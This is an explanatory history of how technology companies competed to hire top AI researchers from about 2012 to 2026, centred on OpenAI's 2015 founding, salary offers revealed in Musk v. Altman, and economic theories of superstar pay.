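# The competition for top AI researchers, from OpenAI's founding in 2015 to 2026

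## AI researchers and the labs that hired them before 2015

AI researchers work out how to build and train artificial intelligence systems. Since about 2012, technology companies have competed for a small number of them. The companies have offered salaries far above what universities pay and packages worth many millions of dollars, and have sometimes bought whole companies to hire their staff. The main bidders run frontier labs, which are companies or divisions that train AI models among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, now one of the best-known frontier labs, hired its founding team in 2015, and Google made Ilya Sutskever, a member of that team, a large offer to stay.

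The high prices paid for AI researchers show that companies believe a few people make a great difference to AI and cannot easily be replaced. It is harder to establish whether this belief is true.

### What a researcher does

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, a computer feeds it examples, compares its output with the desired output, and changes the weights to shrink the difference. The standard method, backpropagation, makes these changes layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Deep learning is training networks with many layers.

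A researcher looks for changes that make the trained network better, such as a new arrangement of layers, different data or another way of scoring the output. Researchers usually test an idea on a small network, study the result, and decide whether to try it in a larger and more expensive run. Most ideas fail, so much of the skill is in choosing which experiments to run and judging what they show, an ability people in the field call research taste. Engineers build the software that spreads a training run over many chips and keeps it fast and free of faults. Managers decide who works on what and which team gets the chips.

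In practice, research and engineering overlap. One example is AlexNet, an image-recognition network that three people built at the University of Toronto in 2012. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) gives its history for the Computer History Museum in California. Ilya Sutskever, then a graduate student, believed that neural networks would improve with more data, and he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to test this on a very large set of pictures. Krizhevsky, who had a rare ability to make code run fast on graphics chips, wrote the program and spent a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton, led the project, paid for the chips and supplied several technical ideas. "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work", Hinton told the museum, adding that he himself got the Nobel Prize. His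 joke understates his own part, but it shows how much of a research result can be engineering.

The other main input is compute, the computing power that a lab uses to train, test and run its models. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and graphics chips (GPUs) can do many of these multiplications at once. In an interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in the 2026 podcast series *Machine Learning*, Hinton described training what he now calls a tiny language model in the mid-1980s, on 104 examples, with another eight to test it. It predicted the last item in a short string of symbols from the items before it, which is essentially what today's chatbots do with words. He and his colleagues thought they could now solve everything, but for the next quarter of a century the method mostly worked only on small problems. Hinton now thinks the main reason was a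 shortage of data and compute.

Hinton had a sound idea but could do little with it until computers were powerful enough, which should temper any estimate of what one person is worth. That history also explains why compute helps a company recruit. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, said in MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) that the company had offered Hinton the chance to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

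### Why there were so few experts

By the early 1970s most AI researchers had given up on neural networks. The dominant school, symbolic AI, tried to write down knowledge and rules of reasoning. Hinton's doctoral supervisor at Edinburgh switched to symbolic AI at about the time Hinton arrived, and they argued about neural networks for five years. The hostility lasted for decades. In the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he recalled that people in AI "basically refused" to let neural-network work into their journals. Students who wanted an academic career had good reason to pick another subject.

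A few university groups kept working on neural networks. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987. Yann LeCun, who worked with him there as a postdoctoral researcher, later taught at New York University, and Yoshua Bengio led a group in Montreal. Jürgen Schmidhuber had a laboratory in Switzerland. From 2004 to 2013, Hinton also directed a neural-computation programme funded by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, according to a University of Toronto biography.

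The first sign of a change came in speech recognition, where Hinton's group showed around 2009 that a neural network could do part of the job slightly better than the best existing technology. The speech teams at IBM, Microsoft and Google then switched to neural networks. Results in image recognition made a bigger impression. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University had assembled ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs far larger than any before it, and from 2010 she ran a yearly contest in which programs had five guesses at what each photograph showed. Hinton told Mitchell that the best systems had stalled at an error rate of about 25%, and that AlexNet reduced it to 15% or 16%, depending on how one counts. By Hsu's account, almost none of the leading papers in computer vision used neural networks before that result, and almost all of them did afterwards.

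Companies now wanted deep-learning experts, but universities had trained few of them. Fortune reported in 2016 that Google had gone from two deep-learning projects in 2012 to more than 1,000. Bengio estimated in January 2014 that the world had only about 50 deep-learning experts, many of them still graduate students. He planned to increase the number of students he was training from four to 15, but a doctorate takes years, so there could not be many new experts until the late 2010s.

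In the same month that Bengio gave his figure, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said that Microsoft alone had gone from four full-time deep-learning experts to 70 in three years. Both men knew the field well, so they cannot have meant the same thing by "expert". Bengio was presumably counting people who could lead new research, and Lee people who could do the work competently. People who could lead research were extremely scarce. A rich company could add competent practitioners quickly, although Lee said he would have hired more if he could have found them. How replaceable a researcher looks depends a good deal on how one defines an expert.

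### Two purchases: DNNresearch and DeepMind

After AlexNet, large companies began asking Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever to work for them or sell to them. The chair of the University of Toronto's computer science department, an expert on auctions, advised Hinton to hold one, because many buyers were interested and nobody knew what the three were worth. The researchers set up a company, DNNresearch, solely to sell themselves.

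Hinton gave a reason for that step in December 2025, in a public conversation with the Google engineer Jeff Dean (introduced in Jacobs, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*). According to TeamDay's unsigned summary, *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, he said that companies keep separate budgets for acquisitions and salaries, and that the acquisition budget is ten times the size of the salary budget. The remark was half a joke, and the summary is a weak source, but a company in this market may indeed pay far more for a firm with three employees than it would offer the same three people in wages.

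The auction took place in December 2012 in a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, during the field's main conference. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu, and DeepMind, a small London start-up that dropped out early. Each new bid had to raise the price by $1 million. The sellers stopped the auction at $44 million, a price that Fortune (2024) also reports, and chose Google. They could not imagine a use for more money and had begun to care more about whom they would work for. Hinton had spent the previous summer at Google with Dean and liked the group. He also could not fly at the time, which ruled out visits to China.

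Split equally, $44 million is a little under $15 million a person. The sellers stopped the bidding, so the figure is only the minimum that the most eager buyer would have paid. Google was paying much more for the people than for the technology. It did get the rights to the AlexNet code, but the team had already published its method, and rivals could read it.

In January 2014, Google confirmed that it had bought DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Google would not give the price. AFP's report, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), cited figures between $400 million and $500 million. The Guardian first published $400 million, then changed it to £400 million, or about $650 million.

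For that money Google got about 50 employees and no commercial product, according to Fortune's *For Google a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014). DeepMind did have one striking result, a program that learned seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score, without instructions, and beat an expert human player at three of them. Even so, contemporaries saw the deal as a way to hire people. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quotes the news site Re/code, whose sources called the deal largely a talent acquisition and said that Google's chief executive, Larry Page, had led it himself. Bengio thought that about a dozen of the world's 50 or so experts worked at DeepMind, and that this was the main reason Google bought it.

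The price per person depends on who is counted. Dividing the reported price among the dozen experts gives $33 million to $54 million each, two to four times the DNNresearch price only 13 months earlier, but assigns no value to the other 38 or so employees, the software or the working organisation. Dividing it among all 50 employees gives $8 million to $13 million each, less than Google paid per person for Hinton and his students. The two deals therefore do not establish that the price of a top researcher rose in 2013, but they do show that Google would pay tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for a research team with nothing to sell.

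The best-known remark on ordinary pay comes from Lee, who told Bloomberg Businessweek that a world-class deep-learning expert had cost "about the same as a top NFL quarterback prospect" the year before (quoted in pbokelly, 2014, *The Race to Buy the Human Brains Behind Deep Learning Machines*). The quarterback directs the attack in American football and is usually a team's best-paid player; a prospect is one about to turn professional. MIT Technology Review took Lee to mean a seven-figure salary. Lee was an employer describing his own costs, and he gave no number, so the comparison indicates little more than an order of magnitude.

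Money did not move everyone. Bengio stayed at his university, saying he didn't think that earning ten times more would make him happier.

### Three meanings of "hard to replace"

People who say that a top researcher is hard to replace may mean that the person produces far more than the next-best candidate would, knows things that others would need a long time to relearn, or attracts other good people. A high price could reflect any of these, or it could be a pre-emptive bid, which a company makes partly to keep someone from working for a rival. To tell these explanations apart, one has to look at what happens when people arrive and leave. Even that evidence can mislead, because people often leave a lab that is already in trouble.

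The right way to test whether a top researcher raises a lab's output is to compare them with the best person the lab could actually hire instead, working with the same compute and colleagues. A comparison with the average researcher would make almost any expert look irreplaceable. The claim would be stronger if a lab fell behind its rivals after losing someone and stayed behind once a well-qualified successor had settled in. It would be weaker if the successor did about as well, or if separate groups kept making the same discoveries at nearly the same time.

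In 2011 Dan Cireşan and others in Schmidhuber's laboratory trained a network similar to AlexNet on graphics chips and won four image-recognition contests with it, on smaller collections of pictures. According to Hinton, LeCun also saw that a neural network could win on ImageNet, but the students and postdoctoral researchers he asked to try it all declined. So at least three groups had the idea. The Toronto group also had a student who insisted on the project and another who, in Hinton's opinion, wrote much better code for the purpose than anybody else ever had. Without them, somebody else would probably have got the same result, perhaps a year or two later.

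**Tacit knowledge** is know-how that people gain by doing the work and that nobody has fully written down, such as which settings make a training run fail or which promising ideas the team has already tried. If it matters, rivals with the published paper and enough compute should still struggle for a long time, but catch up quickly once they hire someone from the original team. If outsiders can match the result from the paper alone, it matters much less. Unlike a gap in talent, a loss of tacit knowledge shrinks as others learn, and a lab can protect against it by spreading the know-how among more people.

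The early evidence here is fairly unfavourable to the claim. Andrew Zisserman was one of the vigorous opponents of neural networks in computer vision until he saw the AlexNet results. Hinton told Mitchell that about a year later, Zisserman's group was making better networks than Toronto's. But Zisserman had very good junior colleagues, and the Toronto team had published its method. A lab that kept its methods secret might hold a lead for longer, and even a year's lead can be worth a great deal to a company.

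If well-known researchers attract others to a lab, more former colleagues and strong applicants should follow them than follow other hires, and should name them as a reason. Some should also leave when those researchers do. Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to run its new AI group, and his New York University colleague Rob Fergus took a job there as well. This fits that pattern, but Facebook was recruiting from a very small pool and might have hired Fergus anyway. The Lake Tahoe auction is better evidence, since the sellers gave up the chance of a higher price. Hinton has said he did so because he wanted to work with Jeff Dean, who was known chiefly for engineering.

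## How OpenAI and Google competed for researchers in 2015: emails and testimony

In the summer of 2015, a little over two years after Ilya Sutskever joined Google, a group from outside the company asked him to help start a rival laboratory. Google tried hard to keep him. Much of the contest is now public because Elon Musk, a member of the group, later sued OpenAI, and emails from the time came out during the dispute. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is an online collection of them in date order. Several of the people involved also testified at a trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Where the emails and the testimony differ, the emails deserve more trust because people wrote them as events happened, with no lawsuit in mind. However, the two sides had some say in which emails became public.

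Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. His partners were Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator (YC), which invests in batches of start-ups, and Greg Brockman, who had just left the payments company Stripe.

### Building a team, May to November 2015

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and expected to attract "many of the top ~50" people. This was ambitious, since Yoshua Bengio had counted only about 50 deep-learning experts worldwide the year before. By June Altman was talking about an initial group of seven to ten.

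Altman wanted a non-profit to own the technology, so he could not offer researchers shares in the lab, the usual reward for joining a start-up. Instead he proposed a competitive salary and a stake in YC's start-ups. Researchers could still get rich, but their gains would not depend on what they built, which he hoped would remove some conflicts of interest. He also asked Musk to visit about once a month, or at least to back the lab in public, to help with recruiting.

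That summer Altman arranged a dinner in Menlo Park, California. According to Brockman's *My path to OpenAI*, the guests included Musk, Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival lab Anthropic. They concluded that the new organisation had to be a non-profit, so that no other incentive would compete with its mission, and that it would need the best researchers in the world. They discussed whether anyone could assemble such a team from scratch and decided it was "not obviously impossible". Brockman volunteered to work on the project full-time. In a later post, he recalled that it still lacked a technical visionary. Sutskever, who had struck him at the dinner as the clear expert in the room, was an obvious candidate.

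Brockman then had to get several people to commit at once. In Summify's automatic summary of an interview, he calls this the "symmetry problem", presumably because each researcher wanted to know who else was joining before answering. His solution was a trip to Napa, the Californian wine region, before he had made any official offers. Wojciech Zaremba, a Polish researcher finishing a doctorate at New York University, met Altman, Sutskever, John Schulman and Andrej Karpathy there. According to the page for Brockman's interview on the podcast *The Knowledge Project*, the group also drew up a three-step technical plan on the trip. The plan began with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and went on to unsupervised learning, in which it learns from unlabelled data.

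The Napa trip is modest evidence that good researchers attract others. Brockman had no laboratory or contract to show the candidates, only one another and the plan they had made. Hinton and his students had also picked Google partly for the colleagues they would have there.

In October, Altman suggested that the lab start with a $100 million commitment from Musk, according to trial exhibits described by The Verge's Hayden Field in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. Altman was also courting Bill Gates, and thought Mark Zuckerberg would probably decline because Facebook had its own AI lab. In November, Musk wrote that he was "super impressed with everyone so far" and offered the lab huge amounts of sensor data from Tesla's cars.

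By 22 November Brockman was sending out offer letters. Each recruit would get a salary of $175,000 and, in return for advising YC, 0.25% of every YC batch that started while they were there. Musk disliked the stock because he thought that paying a non-profit's staff in another organisation's shares made their incentives less clear. He asked for the standard offer to be a cash bonus, earned gradually, that recruits could choose to take as YC or perhaps SpaceX stock.

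### The $1 billion figure and the launch

Musk also objected to the sum in the draft announcement. He told Brockman that the lab needed "a much bigger number than $100M" to avoid sounding hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed $1 billion and said he would cover whatever the other donors did not.

Musk wanted the announcement of OpenAI to appeal mainly to researchers. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent", he wrote to Altman on 8 December. His draft admitted that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". The published version, *Introducing OpenAI* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015), replaces this with "the work is difficult" and does not mention pay.

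Fortune (2015) reported at the launch that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the announced $1 billion over the next few years. In February 2016, when Altman warned that salaries in the field would push costs above his original plan, Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, with another $15 million a year from Altman and other donors. That comes to $105 million, close to the figure Musk had called too small to announce. Musk ended up giving about $38 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial, and Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that lawyers pressed him in court about the shortfall. Brockman's notes from November 2017, printed in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record Musk complaining that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash and that other people named on the website had given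 nothing. Still, the announced figure gave researchers deciding whether to leave Google a reason to think the lab would exist in a few years.

OpenAI launched on Friday 11 December, the week of the field's main conference, NIPS, in Montreal. At 11.30 that morning Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind, the London lab Google had bought the year before, would make massive counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI the next day "to try to kill it". He wrote that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people" at the conference, and asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Altman believed the mission already motivated them all, but thought a raise would signal that OpenAI would look after them.

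Musk replied, "Has Ilya come back with a solid yes?" He offered to phone anyone who was wavering. At 12.15, 75 minutes before the news was due out, Altman answered that Sutskever was committed and "just gave his word". Soon after, he added that the team felt great and was saying things like "bring on the deepmind offers".

Altman was telling Musk, who would pay for the raise, a rumour about DeepMind's plans. When Brockman sent Musk a list of salary figures two months later, he mentioned a DeepMind offer to only one member of the founding team. DeepMind may still have made many offers, but the emails show only that OpenAI's leaders expected them.

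That afternoon Musk congratulated the new staff. He wrote that rival organisations had them "outmanned and outgunned" and that the most important task was to recruit the best people. He advised looking at obviously brilliant students who had not finished their degrees, so that they would join before making a breakthrough. This was sensible advice for an organisation with less money than its rivals, since researchers cost far less to hire before a famous result than after it. The advice assumes that such people can be spotted early. If they can, there were more potential top researchers than the few established names everyone was competing for.

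### What the founders gave up

On 21 February 2016 Brockman wrote to Musk for guidance on OpenAI's first full-time offers since the launch. He said the lab had responded to counteroffers the day after the announcement by raising the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. In return, it had asked each person to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers and trust the lab to take care of them. He then listed what he knew about pay elsewhere.

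| Person or group | Employer or bidder | Yearly pay, according to Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Founding team, original offer | OpenAI | $175,000 salary, plus YC stock |
| Founding team, after the raise | OpenAI | $275,000 salary, plus 0.25% in YC stock |
| New recruits, early 2016 | OpenAI | $175,000 salary, plus a $125,000 bonus or stock of equal value |
| John Schulman | DeepMind (offer) | $250,000 in total; he thought he could easily get $300,000 |
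| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook's AI lab (spoken offer) | About $1.25 million |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook (existing job) | $800,000, much of it in vesting stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google (existing job) | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
| Unnamed candidates | Apple (offers) | $550,000 in cash, presumably plus stock |

After the raise, Schulman's salary at OpenAI was higher than DeepMind's entire offer. He gave up at most the extra money he thought he could negotiate, so his case does not fit the usual story of idealists turning down fortunes.

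Zaremba gave up far more. Facebook offered him about four and a half times his OpenAI salary, though he had not yet finished his doctorate. He told Wired in 2016 that several competitors made him offers shortly before OpenAI's launch, and that the amounts were "borderline crazy" (*Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024)). The companies were probably bidding at least partly to keep him from joining OpenAI, since a student's expected research alone is unlikely to explain such large offers at that moment. But Facebook made its offer only in conversation, and a company can name a large number more freely before it has to put it in writing.

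The comparison also depends on how one values the YC stock. Brockman assumed that the researchers could not sell it for eight years, and he took 20% off its value for each year of waiting. Stock worth $750,000 at the end would then be worth $750,000 × 0.8⁸, or about $126,000, at the start, so he treated 0.12% of YC stock as equal to a $125,000 bonus. At the same rate, the founders' 0.25% comes to about $260,000. Brockman did not spell out whether they received that much every year. If they did, their package was worth about $535,000, which is nearly double the salary alone but well below Goodfellow's $765,000 at Google. The founders could also swap their stock for a $125,000 yearly bonus, but by Brockman's arithmetic this would have been a poor trade, and he did not know of anyone who had made it.

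Tulloch, a Facebook engineer who would attract far larger offers after 2023, was close to saying yes to OpenAI but worried about the large pay cut. Goodfellow said money was not his main concern, though he wanted to be able to buy a house in the San Francisco area. Brockman rated Goodfellow as one of the top two scientists in the field whom OpenAI did not have, and expected Google to fight for him. Brockman also suspected that OpenAI had lost an intern over pay, since it offered $9,000 a month while Facebook added free housing and Google paid about $11,000.

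Brockman asked whether to keep offering a flat salary. Musk told him to offer more and, if necessary, to revisit what existing staff earned. Unless OpenAI hired the world's best people, he wrote, it would "get whipped by Deepmind". Within three months of announcing a lab that would use its mission to compete for researchers, OpenAI's leaders had raised the founders' salaries by 57% and abandoned their pay ceiling for new hires. The mission made lower offers acceptable, but OpenAI still couldn't offer far less than its competitors.

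### What the witnesses said in 2026

Brockman listed Sutskever, himself and their colleague Trevor Blackwell as special cases and gave no figures for Sutskever, though he mentioned "the numbers they threw at Ilya", meaning Google's. The first precise figure in this record came ten years later. Sutskever turned down $6 million a year from Google, according to WIRED's report on his testimony of 11 May 2026 (*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*). Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI lawsuits, reported that the money was for working at DeepMind (*Musk v. Altman trial week 3*). Google owned DeepMind, so the two reports may both be right, but Sutskever worked at Google Brain, Google's own deep-learning group in California. It is therefore unclear whether Google offered the money to keep him there or to move him to DeepMind.

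Brockman's 2016 remark supports the claim that the offer was very large, but the exact amount comes only from Sutskever's recollection. Sutskever's terms at OpenAI were different from everyone else's, so subtracting $275,000 from $6 million would not show how much he gave up. He could also afford to refuse the offer because, unlike Zaremba, he had shared in the $44 million that Google paid for DNNresearch three years earlier.

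Musk told the court that he had recruited Sutskever himself. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him as saying that he came up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people and provided all of the initial funding. He said that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay, and that Page never spoke to Musk again. Elsewhere, Musk has named Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as his opponent in the contest for Sutskever. Both versions can be true, since all three men had reason to want Sutskever at Google, but the difference between them is a reason to be cautious about the details of either.

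The emails make Musk's part look less heroic. Altman made the first proposal in them, on 25 May, and Brockman did the day-to-day recruiting and wrote the offer letters. On the day of the launch, Musk had to ask Altman whether Sutskever had agreed. But Altman had wanted Musk's name from the start because it would attract people, and on the morning of the launch Musk called recruiting his top priority and offered to phone anyone with doubts. Many of his conversations with Sutskever may never have been mentioned in an email. In the University of Toronto's *This U of T alum is leading AI research*, Sutskever traced the idea to the dinner conversation among the four of them and others. More than one person can deserve credit for recruiting a researcher, since a candidate can need both an invitation from a friend and a salary guaranteed by a billionaire.

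All of the witnesses had a lot to gain or lose from the case. Sutskever put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, and Musk was demanding $150 billion in damages and fundamental changes to how the company is run (Reuters' *Former OpenAI executive Sutskever discloses nearly 7 billion stake in AI firm* (2026)). Brockman had acknowledged holding about $30 billion in shares. Altman was defending his job and reputation. Musk owned a competing lab, xAI, and in 2025 had made an unsolicited $97 billion bid for control of OpenAI, which Altman suggested was an attempt to slow down a competitor (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)).

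Sutskever is the most believable of them on recruitment. He had fallen out with Altman and Brockman after helping to remove Altman as chief executive for a few days in 2023, and his testimony hurt Altman on some points and helped OpenAI on others. The $6 million story makes him look good, but it mattered little to the lawsuit.

An advisory jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. No court therefore ruled on whether the founders broke a promise or on who had recruited whom.

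### The case for a rival to Google

The founders could offer researchers a reason to join besides salary. Musk told the jury that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He also described a quarrel in which Page called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI. According to Roytburg (2026), a shared fear of what Google might do with the technology brought Musk and Altman together.

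The reasoning behind OpenAI was roughly that somebody was going to build very powerful AI, and Google was likely to be first. A single company with that technology would have far too much power, so the world needed a strong lab without shareholders that would share its results widely. To be a counterweight, the lab had to work at the front of the field, which required researchers whom Google also wanted. Recruiting them would strengthen OpenAI and also deprive Google of their work.

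One objection is that a second strong lab gives the first a reason to hurry. Each then has less time to check that its systems are safe, and neither can slow down without letting the other get ahead. Musk's emails suggest he felt he was in a race. By February 2016 he was demanding a "high sense of urgency" and writing that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress.

Hassabis raised a related worry in January 2016, when he wrote to Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Musk shared the message with his colleagues, including its link to an essay on the subject. Sutskever summarized the essay's argument: if AI improves very suddenly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe one. He did not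 dispute this. He answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should share in the benefits. For the time being, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Researchers build their reputations by publishing, so the freedom to publish was in effect a benefit of the job.

Altman had in a sense answered the race objection in his first email. If nobody can stop AI, refusing to compete only decides who builds it. The other founders could add that Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already bidding for the same people, so OpenAI was joining an existing race. But that competition is hard to reconcile with the claim that Google had everything. Altman testified that he almost did not start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026)).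 A leader with no close rival has room to be careful, and OpenAI aimed to become a close rival. A weak competitor might be no better. In January 2018, when OpenAI was short of money, Karpathy wrote that a lab that could not seriously compete but kept publishing might be making things worse, because Google could copy its advances for free.

When the founders discussed a for-profit company in 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the structure he wanted could give him sole control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans. They wrote that they shared his fear of a dictatorship under Hassabis, so it was a bad idea to create a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

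Later events support the objectors on the question of speed. Three people at the 2015 dinner later started more competitors: Amodei helped found Anthropic, Musk founded xAI, and Sutskever founded his own lab in 2024. OpenAI's founders had wanted a counterweight to Google, and Google did not end up leading alone. But the race also became more crowded, with people they had recruited leading much of it.

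### Top people or large computers

On 19 February 2016, two days before Brockman's email about pay, Sutskever told Musk he thought a lack of key ideas was holding AI back, and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people". He considered big computer clusters well worth having but less important. He conceded that computers might also be too slow, but said nobody could tell yet.

He soon changed the emphasis, as emails that OpenAI (2024) published in its own defence show. In June 2017 he wrote that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. He explained that until recently a large cluster could run many experiments in parallel but could not speed up a single big one. A university group with a few machines could therefore keep up with Google, whose only advantage was that it could try more things. Then several groups worked out how to spread one training run over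 hundreds of chips. An experiment 100 times larger than one machine could manage now took about the same time, and the minimum cluster a lab needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

A month later, he wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He argued that researchers lose track of what they are doing if a run takes longer, and use a bigger model if it is shorter. Hardware speed therefore limits what anyone can discover, he reasoned, and with enough of it "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips and Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000. He put the purchase cost at up to $12 million, the amount Google had offered him for two years' work.

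In the same email he still asked to expand the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020, because the number of smart people trying out ideas was now a bottleneck. But while in 2016 he had expected ideas to come from a few exceptional scientists, by 2017 he expected them to follow once a lab had enough machines and able people, which makes any one of those people easier to replace.

When the judge asked him in court in May 2026 how more computing had helped OpenAI, he compared it to the difference between an ant and a cat. He said the non-profit had needed a for-profit arm because "if there's no funding, there is no big computer". By then he had $7 billion at stake in that arm. He also had something to gain from his earlier statements. In 2016 he was one of the top people whose importance he was describing, and in 2017 he was asking a donor for chips. The technical explanation is the best reason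 to take the change seriously, since it does not depend on his motives.

In 2015, Sutskever believed that a small team could give up access to Google's computers without losing much. If Google's managers agreed, they would have thought that any researcher who left could become a serious competitor within months, which may explain why the bidding was so fierce. After 2017, a researcher who left would also need a backer with a very large computer to compete.

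### Who stayed and who left

These events give a good idea of what some companies were willing to pay in 2015, and show that a few researchers refused large sums. They are much weaker evidence of what those researchers were worth, because nobody can rerun the next ten years with Sutskever at Google and someone else in his place at OpenAI. Google's offer is not a reliable measure of his worth either, since it may have been partly a pre-emptive bid. The emails, which few people would have read if OpenAI had failed, are about people who said yes or came close, and hardly mention those who took the money and stayed at Google or Facebook.

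The day after the launch, OpenAI had asked its team to promise to ignore counteroffers, but the promise did not keep the team together for long. Early in 2017 Musk asked OpenAI to send people to help fix Tesla's self-driving software. According to OpenAI, Karpathy, Sutskever, Brockman and a colleague, Scott Gray, spent significant time on it. In June Musk, who was still OpenAI's largest donor and a member of its board, hired Karpathy away to run Tesla's computer-vision work. "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me", he wrote. In February 2018, as he was leaving the board, Musk texted that he would actively try to move three or four more people from OpenAI to Tesla. Altman testified that Musk had also demotivated some key researchers by ranking their accomplishments, and that morale rose when he left.

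Goodfellow, the scientist Brockman had expected Google to fight for, joined OpenAI in 2016 and returned to Google about a year later. By July 2024, only four of the 11 founders still worked at OpenAI, including Brockman and Zaremba.

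## Why a lab might pay millions for one person: economic theory

Google could sensibly have offered Ilya Sutskever $6 million a year even if he was only slightly better than the next candidate. Economists have studied several markets in which people of nearly equal ability earn very different amounts. They argue that pay depends on both the size of what a person works on and how rare their skill is.

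### From opera singers to chief executives

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why a few performers earn so much more than others who are almost as good. One reason he gave is that listeners will seek out a slightly better singer, because two mediocre concerts are a poor substitute for an excellent one. Recording and broadcasting also let one singer reach millions of people with about the same effort as a single performance. The best singers can therefore take most of the audience and the money. The economist Robert H. Frank points out that opera fans around the world can now watch the Metropolitan Opera in cinemas, while local companies have been closing.

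Employers have a similar problem, because they cannot combine several workers into one very good one. Autor (2026) explains in the MIT lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities* that when an employer has to assign one person to a job, wages need not be proportional to skill.

AI research fits this description fairly well. A better way to train a model takes the same effort to invent whether a lab uses it on 100 chips or 100,000. Unlike a singer, who can collect money from every recording, a lab usually earns nothing when rivals copy a method it has published. A good idea is therefore worth most to a lab that has a lot of compute and can keep it secret for a while.

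Frank applies the same reasoning to company bosses. If a company earns $10 billion a year and the better of two candidates would raise that by 3%, choosing the better one is worth $300 million.

### A formula for executive pay

Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), turned this idea into a formula. In their model, each large firm needs one chief executive, and a better one raises its earnings by a larger percentage. A given percentage is worth more dollars at a larger firm, so the largest firm outbids the others for the best manager, the next largest gets the next best, and so on. The resulting pay is

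w(n) = D(r) × S(r)^(β/α) × S(n)^(γ − β/α)

The symbols mean the following:

- w(n) is the pay of the nth most talented chief executive, who runs the nth largest firm.
- S(n) is the size of that firm, measured by the market value of its shares plus its debt.
- r is the rank of a reference firm, here the 250th largest, and S(r) is its size.
- α measures how quickly firms get smaller as one goes down the ranking. It is about 1, so the tenth-largest firm is roughly a tenth the size of the largest.
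- β describes how the gaps in talent between neighbouring managers change near the top of the ranking. Gabaix and Landier put it at about 2/3.
- γ measures how a manager's effect grows with the size of the firm. At γ = 1, which fits their data, the effect in dollars is proportional to size.
- D(r) is a number that is the same for every firm. It equals −C × r × T′(r) / (αγ − β), where C is the strength of talent's effect on earnings and T′(r) is the change in talent from one rank to the next at the reference firm. T′(r) is negative because talent falls as the rank number rises, so D(r) is positive.

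With these values, pay is proportional to S(r)^(2/3) × S(n)^(1/3). In any one year, a firm eight times as large as another pays its chief executive twice as much. But if every large firm doubles in size, their chief executives' pay also doubles, even though none of them has become more talented. Gabaix and Landier use this result to explain why the pay of American chief executives and the value of large American firms both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003.

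They also estimated how much talent differs at the top. If the 250th-largest firm, worth $25 billion, could replace its chief executive for a year with the best one in the country at no extra cost, its market value would rise by 0.016%, or about $4 million. But in the model, the best executive earns 530% more than the 250th. Starting from the median pay of $8.34 million, that is about $44 million extra, so the 250th firm is right not to bid for the best executive.

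Gabaix and Landier inferred talent from pay and firm size, assuming that firms bid sensibly, so their estimate cannot prove that executives are worth what they earn. The estimate does not depend much on the details of their formula, though. If a $25 billion firm declines to pay $25 million more for a better boss, it presumably expects that person to add less than 0.1% to its value. Firms' expectations may also be wrong, and Gabaix and Landier think executives differ more in talent than employers can detect.

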